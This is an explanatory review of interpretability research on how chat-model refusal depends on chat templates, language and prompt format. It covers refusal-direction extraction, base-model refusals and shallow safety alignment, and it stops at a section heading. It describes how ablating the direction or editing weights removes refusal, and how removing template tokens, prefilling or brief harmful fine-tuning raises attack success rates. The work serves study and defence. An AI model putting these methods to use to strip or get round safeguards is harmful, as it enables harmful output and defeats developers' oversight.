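# How language-model refusal depends on chat templates, language and prompt format

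## Chat templates and the refusal direction

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, which includes answering questions, following instructions, and declining some requests. Researchers call the last of these refusal. Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they fit a model to a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. In the second stage, they train the base model on conversations, partly by showing it good replies and partly by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. During this stage, the model learns to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons and to answer the rest.

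The second stage also teaches the model to use a chat template, a fixed arrangement of text and special symbols that software wraps around every message to mark who is speaking and where the message starts and stops. The model therefore learns to refuse within this template, and mostly in English.

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, traced refusal in open chat models to a single direction in the models' internal activations. They used English requests in each model's own template. Judging whether the same account holds for a request in Thai, or for plain text with no template, requires some knowledge of what the template does and how the researchers found the direction.

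### From a request to a sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A chat model's vocabulary also contains special tokens, which do not represent ordinary text and serve only as markers.

Meta's documentation for *Llama 3.1*, an open-weight model family from 2024, illustrates the prompt format with the question "What is the capital of France?" The prompt starts with a marker for the beginning of the text, followed by a system message, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the model. In this example, the system message contains two dates and a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. A header with the word "user" follows, and then the question. The template adds five more tokens after the question mark. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,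 2025) lists these tokens and their positions.

| Position | Token | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | end-of-turn marker | closes the user's message |
| −4 | start-of-header marker | opens the label of the next message |
| −3 | the word "assistant" | names the speaker of the next message |
| −2 | end-of-header marker | closes the label |
| −1 | a blank line | separates the label from the reply |

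Positions are numbered backwards from the end of the prompt because requests vary in length but the ending is fixed. Position −5 always holds the end-of-turn marker, and the last token of the request, here the question mark, is at −6. The five tokens in the table are called the post-instruction tokens, or the template region.

According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama 3 prompt may contain one system message and several alternating user and assistant turns, but it must end with the last user message followed by the assistant header. The model's reply starts right after the blank line that follows this header. Meta also tells developers to follow the format closely, including the newlines.

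For the base model of the same family, Meta gives a much simpler format, called a raw completion, with only the beginning-of-text marker before the text and nothing after it. The model continues the text. Because nothing marks the question about France as coming from a user, the model may answer it or write a second quiz question below it. Anyone can also give a chat model text in this format, but the input is then unlike the conversations on which its developers trained it to refuse.

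### The residual stream, and which tokens have read the request

Inside the model, each token position has its own vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models). The vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then takes the vector as input, adds to it, and passes on the sum. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

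Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and $t_i$ for the token at that position. Then

$$x_i^{(1)} = \text{Embed}(t_i)$$

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\!\left(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\right)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\!\left(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\right)$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

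In the second line, attention at position $i$ reads only positions 1 to $i$. The vector at the word "capital" can therefore contain information about "What is the", but none about "France", however many layers the model has. So a model cannot evaluate a whole request at a position in the middle of it. For example, a request can look like a question about household cleaning until the eleventh word changes its meaning.

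The last token of the request is a borderline case. At the question mark the model has read every word the user wrote, but it has no sign yet that the user has finished, and another sentence could follow. The end-of-turn marker at −5 is the first position where the model has the complete request and also the information that it is complete. Everything from there to −1 is in the same situation, and from −1 the model must start its reply. If training has produced some internal signal for "refuse this", these five positions are a natural place to look. (They are not the only place. Wang and colleagues cite research which finds that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.)

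The template tokens also have a statistical advantage, because they are identical in every prompt. The vectors at the last word of a harmful request and the last word of a harmless one differ partly because the words themselves differ. At position −5, both prompts have the same marker, so the two vectors are equal on entry to the first layer. Any difference in later layers must come from the earlier text, through attention.

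### The difference in means

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for the refusal direction at the post-instruction tokens. They ran harmful and harmless English instructions through a model, each inside the model's own chat template. The harmful instructions came from published collections of requests that chat models ought to refuse, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 of each to compute directions and another 32 of each to choose among them.

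For every layer $l$ and every post-instruction position $i$ they averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

The result is a vector pointing from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. With five positions and 32 layers, Llama-3 8B yields 160 of these vectors. The five at the first layer have length zero, for the reason above.

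The subtraction alone doesn't show that a direction affects refusal. The two sets of instructions differ in subject matter, tone and probably typical length as well as harmfulness, and the direction reflects all of these differences. To test whether it affects refusal, one has to change the activations along it and see how the model replies.

### Ablation and addition

Arditi and colleagues changed the activations in two ways. Let $\hat{r}$ be the chosen direction scaled to length one. Ablation removes whatever component an activation has along it:

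$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the amount of $x$ that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. Addition moves an activation along the direction instead:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, addition shifts the average harmless activation at the chosen layer and position onto the average harmful one.

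Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless prompts have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so

$$r = (5, 6) - (2, 2) = (3, 4)$$

which has length 5, and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

A new harmful prompt has activation (5, 5), so its amount along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose amount along the direction is zero. Addition changes the harmless prompt's activation from (1, 3) to (4, 7). This raises its amount along the direction from 3 to 8, close to the harmful average of 7.8. Neither operation changes the part of the activation at right angles to the direction.

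In the example, the harmless prompts average 2.8 along the direction. Ablation moves both harmful and harmless prompts to zero, which is below where harmless prompts normally lie. Experiments are needed to find out whether this damages anything.

Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and every token position, including the tokens of the reply as the model produced them. They also added the vector at every position, but only at the layer from which they had taken it. Adding it at one layer is enough because the residual stream carries it to all later layers, but any later layer may write a removed component back, so ablation has to happen at every layer. Ablation can also be made permanent by applying the same projection to every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, which yields an edited model that cannot write along the direction.

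### Choosing one direction out of many

With both interventions in hand, Arditi and colleagues tried out every candidate on the held-out prompts and kept one per model. They needed a quick measure of refusal for this, since generating and reading full replies for every candidate would have been slow. They used the first token of the reply. A refusal in English tends to open with one of a few words ("I", as in "I cannot", is the usual one), and so for a set $R$ of such tokens they computed

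$$\log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ at the start of its reply. If the refusal tokens together have a probability of 0.9, the value is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. If an intervention pushes them down to 0.05, it falls to about −2.9. Arditi and colleagues call this the refusal metric. Wang and colleagues use the same formula under the name refusal score, which in the earlier paper means something else.

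The winning candidate was the one whose ablation lowered the metric most on harmful prompts, provided that it passed some further conditions:

- Adding the direction to harmless prompts had to make refusal more likely than not, by the same metric.
- Ablating it on harmless prompts had to leave the model's next-token probabilities nearly unchanged. The limit was a KL divergence of 0.1 (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when they are the same).
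- The direction had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers. Very late in the model, a direction may do no more than raise or lower particular output words.

The KL condition rules out directions whose removal stops refusal by breaking the model. It also addresses the asymmetry in the two-dimensional example, since a candidate fails if setting the component of harmless prompts along it to zero greatly changes the model's outputs on those prompts.

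For Llama-3 8B, the selected refusal direction came from position −5, the end-of-turn marker, at layer 12 of 32. The best position and layer varied between models. When Wang and colleagues repeated the extraction on Llama-3.1 8B, which uses the same template, positions −5 and −1 worked best, and refusal directions from different languages were most similar around layer 12. They used a looser KL limit of 0.2, so the threshold is evidently a matter of judgement.

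### Results in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues ran this procedure on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that they could ablate to make the model stop refusing most harmful instructions and write unsafe answers, or add to make it refuse harmless instructions.

For these results they scored whole replies instead of first tokens, using two scores. The refusal score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase, such as an apology or a reminder that the speaker is an AI. This takes little compute, but it can count gibberish as compliance because gibberish contains no such phrase. The safety score helps identify these cases by using a second model, which Meta trained to classify content, to classify the reply as harmful or not. A drop in both scores means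 that the model gave harmful content. The distinction matters for comparing later studies, because a compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse) can differ from an attack success rate (the share that receive a harmful answer), especially when a model is incoherent.

The ablation result alone could mean that the direction is one of several things a model needs in order to refuse, or that removing it merely makes the model worse at recognising its cue to refuse. These explanations make it harder to account for the addition result, in which adding the same vector during an innocuous request produces a refusal. Together, the two results make a good case that the direction has a causal role in refusal for prompts of the type tested.

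It is less clear how broadly to read the word "mediated" in the title. Arditi and colleagues say they do not know what the direction represents in the model. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of manipulating it, but the underlying concept might be closer to danger or harm. They also describe their method for choosing a direction as a set of heuristics that is probably not optimal, and warn that the finding may not extend to untested models, particularly larger and proprietary ones.

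One of their own experiments shows that the prompt format makes a difference. They edited the weights of several models to remove the refusal direction permanently, then measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was about 80 percent without the system prompt and about 23 percent with it. For the Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference. This is likely because the default Llama 2 system prompt spells out safety rules, and a model that has lost its trained tendency to refuse can still follow a written instruction to do so.

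### What the procedure holds constant

Arditi and colleagues had good reasons for their set-up, since the public uses chat models with their templates and developers have tested refusal most in English. But they held the template, the token position and the language constant, so their result alone doesn't show which of these it depends on.

The procedure's most basic dependence is on the template, which makes token positions comparable across prompts. In a raw completion of the question about France, the prompt ends at the question mark, so position −5 is the word "the". In another prompt, it would be a different word at a different point in the request. The averages would then mix activations from different tokens, computed from different fractions of the request. Researchers can still take the direction found inside the template and ablate it or add it in a raw completion. That is a reasonable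 experiment, but a new one, and it can only show that ablation stops refusal if the model already refuses some raw prompts.

All the candidate directions came from post-instruction tokens, so the best one had to come from there. Llama-3 8B's best direction came from the end-of-turn marker, which shows that the marker yielded a better direction than the other four template tokens, but not that it would do better than tokens in the request. The success of ablation also does not show that refusal is determined at the template positions, since the ablation acted on the request and the reply as well. Testing this would require intervening only at the template positions.

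Translating the question about France into Thai, by contrast, changes every token of the request but none of the five tokens after it, which still include the English word "assistant". The direction can therefore be extracted at the same positions. The metric does need to change, because a refusal in Thai does not begin with "I". Wang and colleagues, who report that the English direction transfers to other languages, had to collect the typical opening tokens of refusals separately for each language.

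## Refusal without the chat template, in chat models and base models

The most direct way to test whether refusal depends on the chat template is to leave the template out. Researchers have done this with both chat models and base models. A chat model has the same weights with or without its template, so any change in refusal comes from the missing tokens. A base model never had a template, and its weights also differ from the chat model's, so experiments on base models mainly measure how much of refusal a model acquires before chat training.

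Few of these experiments use a completely raw prompt. Some remove only part of the template, and others give a base model a prompt laid out like a conversation.

### Chat models without the end of the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models bluntly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. They used the normal template first, then removed only the post-instruction tokens, which are the part of the template after the request. In Llama 3, these are the end-of-turn marker and the assistant header. Qwen2 has similar markers, and Llama 2 has only a tag that closes the instruction. The opening part of the template stayed in place, so Llama 3 still had a header with the word "user" before the request.

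| Model | Refusal rate with post-instruction tokens | Refusal rate without them | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 37.1 |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 16.7 |

The July 2026 version has the same figures. Refusal fell in all three models, by far the most in Llama 3. The kind of token removed doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2 lost nearly the same markers as Llama 3 but its refusal rate fell less than half as much.

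Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed the post-instruction tokens. If so, a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it when those tokens are missing. This is consistent with their study of the models' activations, which finds harmfulness represented mainly at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the template.

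Another, more mundane explanation is that the model fails to refuse because it is continuing a text instead of answering a person. The end-of-turn marker shows that the user's message is over, and the assistant header shows that a reply comes next. Without them, the most likely next text may be more of the user's message, or the document the user wants, with no assistant to introduce it.

The refusal rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did for their refusal score, and counted everything else as a non-refusal. Non-refusals would therefore include harmful answers, a few more sentences in the user's voice, and nonsense. They would also include empty outputs, which most software would return if the model's first token were the missing end-of-turn marker. Some of the 41.1 percent of Llama 3's outputs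 without a stock refusal may therefore not comply with the request, and the model's attack success rate could be much lower.

Two sample outputs from Llama 2 could be either text continuation or compliance. Asked for a fake news story, the model began directly with a headline and body text. Asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, it began a chatty piece about stage magicians. The outputs look like text continuation because neither starts with a phrase common in chat models' replies, such as "Sure, here is", but they also look like compliance because both deliver roughly what the user requested.

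The published table covers only harmful requests, so a control with harmless ones would help. If Llama 3 without its post-instruction tokens still answered nearly all everyday questions normally, it would evidently still be treating the text as a message to answer, and the missing refusals would need another explanation. It would also help to test replacing the special tokens with ordinary words that mark a change of speaker. The two explanations may overlap, because refusing is something the assistant does in a conversation, and a marker could trigger refusal simply by indicating that the assistant speaks next.

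Whichever explanation is right, all three models still refused most of the requests, so the post-instruction tokens strengthen refusal but aren't its only source. This result doesn't show what happens without the whole template, because the opening tokens were still present and could have supported the remaining refusals. The direction of the whole template's effect seems to depend on the model. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the template lowers the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but raises it for Qwen3-4B.

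### The refusal direction outside the template

These are all measurements of behaviour. No published study appears to have run the corresponding experiment on the model's internals, which would extract a refusal direction with the template, then ablate or add it in the same chat model without the template. Llama 3 would be a good subject because its refusal rate of 58.9 percent leaves room for ablation to lower it and addition to raise it.

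The nearest evidence is in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and the base models they were made from. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The chat models received the opening part of the template, the instruction, and a newline, while the base models received the same input without the template.

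In both kinds of model, similarity to the refusal direction was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. In the chat models, activity along the direction was therefore present before any post-instruction token, which is evidence against the signal starting only with those tokens. The newline weakens this evidence a little because the same token follows every request and may serve some of the same function as the end-of-turn marker in the full template.

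Based on the measurement in base models, Arditi and colleagues suggested that the representation exists before chat training, which then repurposes it for refusal. They also assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests. If that were right, the direction could be active without the model refusing. But the measurement is correlational, and the appendix includes no intervention to show that the activity affects what a base model writes.

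A change in the type of question can also alter activity along the direction, even with the template in place. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, took multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security and compared them with open-ended versions of the same questions. In the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, they measured cosine similarity to the refusal direction at position −5, the end-of-turn marker. Open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions the figure was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, and the model almost never refused them. (The difference was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, and they treat that result as only suggestive.)

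A complete template is therefore not enough to produce refusal when the prompt sets up a different task. Epifantsev and colleagues also found some evidence that refusal competes with the other task. When they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of a typical refusal opening rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. Disabling ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The increase is small, but it gives some support to the mundane explanation of the AdvBench results, that another likely continuation displaces refusal.

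They also ablated the refusal direction on the multiple-choice prompts, and the probabilities of the answer letters hardly changed. This is unsurprising, since the prompts produced little activity along that direction and no refusals. Ablation would likewise have little effect on any raw completion that the model does not refuse.

### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful instructions, although base models had been assumed not to. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, another public collection, to three base models and to a chat model built on each. They first had to work out what text to put around each instruction.

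| Base model | Chat model for comparison | Format of the base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | the chat model's own template |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B IT | the chat template with small changes, including the speaker label "assistant" in place of "model" |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.1 | plain text with the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:" |

Qwen's base model handled the chat template without trouble. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the template's labels. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, so that the base model would not pick up the behaviour from the description.

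On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful instructions and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless instructions, so the base models were not simply declining everything. Kissane and colleagues also scored refusals by stock phrases, and they checked replies by hand. They credit Qi and colleagues with showing earlier that two other base models refuse.

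However, all of these prompts contain more than the request. Even the plain-text format for LLaMA 1 sets up a dialogue and ends with a label for the assistant. The experiment shows that a base model can predict a refusal when the text indicates that an assistant is about to reply, but it did not test the model on the request alone.

A base model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to how often it gives harmful answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured attack success rates on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, using a separate model as the judge. The rates for the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B were 65.5, 72.1 and 33.3 percent. Kissane and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B, which could have refused at most 27.9 percent of the StrongREJECT prompts. But most of those prompts disguise or reframe the request, while the JailbreakBench instructions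 are direct, so the two results can both be right. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on their exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

### Whether pretraining data explains the refusals

A base model might refuse because its pretraining text already contained refusals by chat models. Developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by then people had posted many of its replies online. Readers of the post, among them Lawrence Chan, objected more broadly that these models may not be base models in the ordinary sense, and the authors added the point to their list of limitations. The technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that includes synthetic text and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove unsafe text.

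Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this objection. Their Qwen3 base model had about half the attack success rate of their Llama and Gemma base models. It also refused 17.2 percent of a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, compared with 6.0 percent for Llama and 0.4 percent for Gemma. Conversations in the pretraining data could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the models.

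Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 to address the worry that base models learn to refuse from ChatGPT output in their training data. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and other sources, such as books and code, make up a small part of the data. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising, so LLaMA 1 did not seem to be reproducing the style of a chat model.

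One reader suggested testing Pythia, a family of models with public training data. The authors replied that they had checked Pythia 12B, which refused 13 percent of harmful requests with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and often wrote nonsense. When they added Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100 percent. Many of these refusals were what they call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

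The 13 percent is the more informative figure. It suggests that training on ordinary web text is enough to produce some refusal, though much less than in the newer models. The 100 percent is harder to interpret because the authors' reply gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so Pythia may have declined nearly everything once it had the description. A phrase such as "I cannot" also counts as a refusal whether the stated reason is harm or inability.

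Still, changing only the prompt raised the base model's refusal rate from 13 to 100 percent, which shows how much its refusals depend on the role in the text. One reader commented that assistants commonly refuse harmful instructions, and another that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The role is also relevant to chat models. The post-instruction tokens of Llama 3 and Qwen2 contain the word "assistant", so removing them takes away a cue to the role as well as the special markers.

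### Transferring refusal directions between base and chat models

A base model and its chat counterpart may both refuse requests but do so in different ways. To test this, Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to extract one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat counterpart, then applied both to the base model. Adding either direction, at an adjustable strength, made the base models refuse over 88 percent of harmful requests and could make them refuse harmless ones too. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, ablating the refusal direction removed nearly all refusals. The researchers conclude that chat training in these two models mostly strengthens a mechanism that pretraining already produced.

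LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Adding a direction still produced refusals, but the direction from the base model often produced incompetent ones. Ablation didn't work in the base model. In Vicuna, it worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with LLaMA 1's. The authors suggest that refusal in LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction, but add that the model's general weakness might also explain the results.

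It is not strange that addition can transfer between models when ablation fails. Let $u$ be a unit vector along the direction that a model actually uses for refusal, and $\hat{r}$ a unit vector from another model, with cosine similarity $c = \hat{r}^{\top}u$. If an activation is $x = su$, ablating $\hat{r}$ leaves

$$u^{\top}\left(x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x\right) = (1 - c^2)\,s$$

along the true direction, while adding $\alpha\hat{r}$ increases the amount by $\alpha c$. With a similarity of 0.6, ablation leaves 64 percent of the refusal component in place. Addition produces 60 percent of the intended shift, and a larger $\alpha$ can make up the rest. Ablation has no strength to adjust, so it is the stricter test of whether two models share a direction. This is a simplified picture, since it ignores how later layers respond, but it fits the results for Vicuna.

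Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and chat models from four families, including the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 models that Kissane and colleagues used. They found that a refusal direction from a chat model works in the base model, but a refusal direction from the base model has limited effect in the chat model. They also found that a direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar before and after chat training, and transferred well. Chat training therefore changes the refusal direction without rearranging all of a model's directions.

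Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why the transfer works only one way. One possibility is that the base model's direction is a less clean estimate of refusal. A base model refuses less consistently, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may reflect subject matter more and refusal less. The chat model's direction would then work better in both models. Chat training may also add refusal mechanisms that the base model's direction doesn't affect.

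These findings are compatible with the results for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 in *Base LLMs refuse too*, since the interventions on those two families were in the base models. But they limit what those results show. A chat direction that controls refusal in a base model is evidence that the base model already had something for the direction to act on, but not that the chat model still refuses the way the base model did.

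The refusal direction also depends on the method of chat training. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three base models in three ways: on example replies, on example replies preceded by reasoning about safety, and on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In every case, the refusal direction moved away from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The directions from plain examples and preference pairs stayed closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning. In the late layers of Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between the two closer directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72. By the formula above, ablating one version's direction in the other would leave between 36 and 48 percent of the refusal component.

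## Output probabilities over the first reply tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two chat models with their base models one token at a time. On harmful requests, each chat model differed from its base model much more in the first few tokens of the reply than in later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means the training that makes a model refuse.

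The comparison covers only output probabilities, which the model produces at the end of its computation. It therefore doesn't establish that refusal is determined at the first reply tokens, which come straight after the chat template.

### Comparing two models token by token

To compare a chat model and a base model at the tenth token of a reply, a researcher has to give both the same first nine tokens. If each model wrote its own reply, the chat model would refuse and the base model would write something else, so the comparison would soon be between unrelated texts.

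Qi and colleagues therefore fixed the replies in advance. They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a public collection that covers 11 kinds of misuse, and generated a harmful answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. They ran every request and answer through the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B and recorded each model's next-token probabilities at every position.

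They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities by KL divergence. For every token in the vocabulary, this takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and then averages these logarithms, with more weight on tokens that the chat model considers likely:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P$ is the chat model's distribution and $Q$ the base model's. Suppose that only three tokens are possible at the start of a reply. The chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9, and "Sure" and "The" 0.05 each. The base model gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The divergence is

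$$0.9\log 9 + 0.05\log 0.125 + 0.05\log 0.1 \approx 1.98 - 0.10 - 0.12 = 1.76$$

Later in the reply, the chat model might give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the base model might give them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The divergence is then about 0.009, so the two models' predictions are nearly the same at that point.

For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the average divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones. At the first token, the context contains none of the answer, so the divergence measures how differently the chat and base models would start a reply. From the second token on, both are continuing a text that the chat model would almost never have started. A low divergence there means that once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

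Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1 percent of its replies to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-IT opened 96.7 percent with "I am unable". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that every refusal they collected from four newer models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, started with "I". The refusal metric of Arditi and colleagues relies on refusals starting in such regular ways.

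### Refusal openings in base models

If the chat models differ from their base models mainly in how they open a reply, a base model given the same opening should behave like a chat model. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting the base models' replies with a few words of refusal and letting the models continue. GPT-4 then rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

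| Opening words supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2 7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening words supplied, the chat versions gave harmful replies in 0 and 2.1 percent of cases, so the longest opening made the base models about as safe as the chat versions by this measure. Conversely, the chat models become much more likely to give harmful content when a reply starts without a refusal.

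Base models can learn this behaviour from ordinary writing, where text that starts with an apology and "I cannot" rarely goes on to do the thing in question. Qi and colleagues conclude that training can take a shortcut, making a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words and relying on what the model learned in pretraining for the rest of the reply.

However, the experimenters chose when the model would refuse by starting every reply with the same words, and all the requests were harmful. A base model whose reply starts with "I apologize, but I cannot" would probably also decline to name the capital of France. A chat model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before it writes anything, which the test doesn't measure. The test shows that a base model can continue a refusal, but not that chat training taught the model only to produce the opening words.

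### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues give an explanation for each of the two usual stages of chat training. In the first, the model imitates example replies written by people, who wouldn't naturally write two sentences of harmful instructions and then refuse. In the second, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

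An extreme case shows how little training needs to change. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training reduces the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even if the second is still 1. The model will then pass any test in which it writes its own reply from the start.

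This explains why training leaves harmful continuations unchanged. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why it also has little effect on the later part of a refusal. When a model trains on an example reply, each update raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 at the start of the reply, this factor is 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.95 after "I cannot fulfill your", the factor is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that if the base model is nearly certain of each token after some point, those tokens provide almost no training signal. Their result also covers training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

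Real base models give the next token a lower probability than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B on 256 requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off, but they describe values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. At 0.5 the signal is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why later tokens get a weaker signal, but not why they would get hardly any.

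### Fine-tuning and the first five tokens

Further training can quickly remove refusal, and it also changes the start of the reply most. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss, its gradient and the divergence from the original chat model were all largest at the first few tokens of the answer. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, and to 87.9 percent after six.

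Harmless training data can have a similar but smaller effect. Chat models often open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while datasets for summarising dialogues or writing database queries go straight to the answer. Because the model assigns a high probability to its usual opening, the early gradients are large. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 22.1 percent, and the remaining several hundred steps added only about three percentage points. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that changing the friendly openings also disrupts refusal openings.

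To test how much the early tokens matter, they penalised changes to the output probabilities during fine-tuning, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the model's attack success rate was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A weak penalty on every token gave almost no protection (86.2 percent). A strong penalty on every token protected refusal, but the model learned new tasks less well. Its score on database queries was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning (92.6 percent compared with 99.1 percent), but on school mathematics problems it got only 2.1 percent right, compared with 41.7 percent. The 4.6 percent result also depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this, the attack success rate was 29.1 percent.

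This is better evidence than the divergence measurements alone, because Qi and colleagues changed the treatment of the early tokens and the behaviour changed with it. However, the penalty applied to outputs, so it discouraged weight changes anywhere in the model that would alter the first five tokens.

### Training a model to refuse partway through a reply

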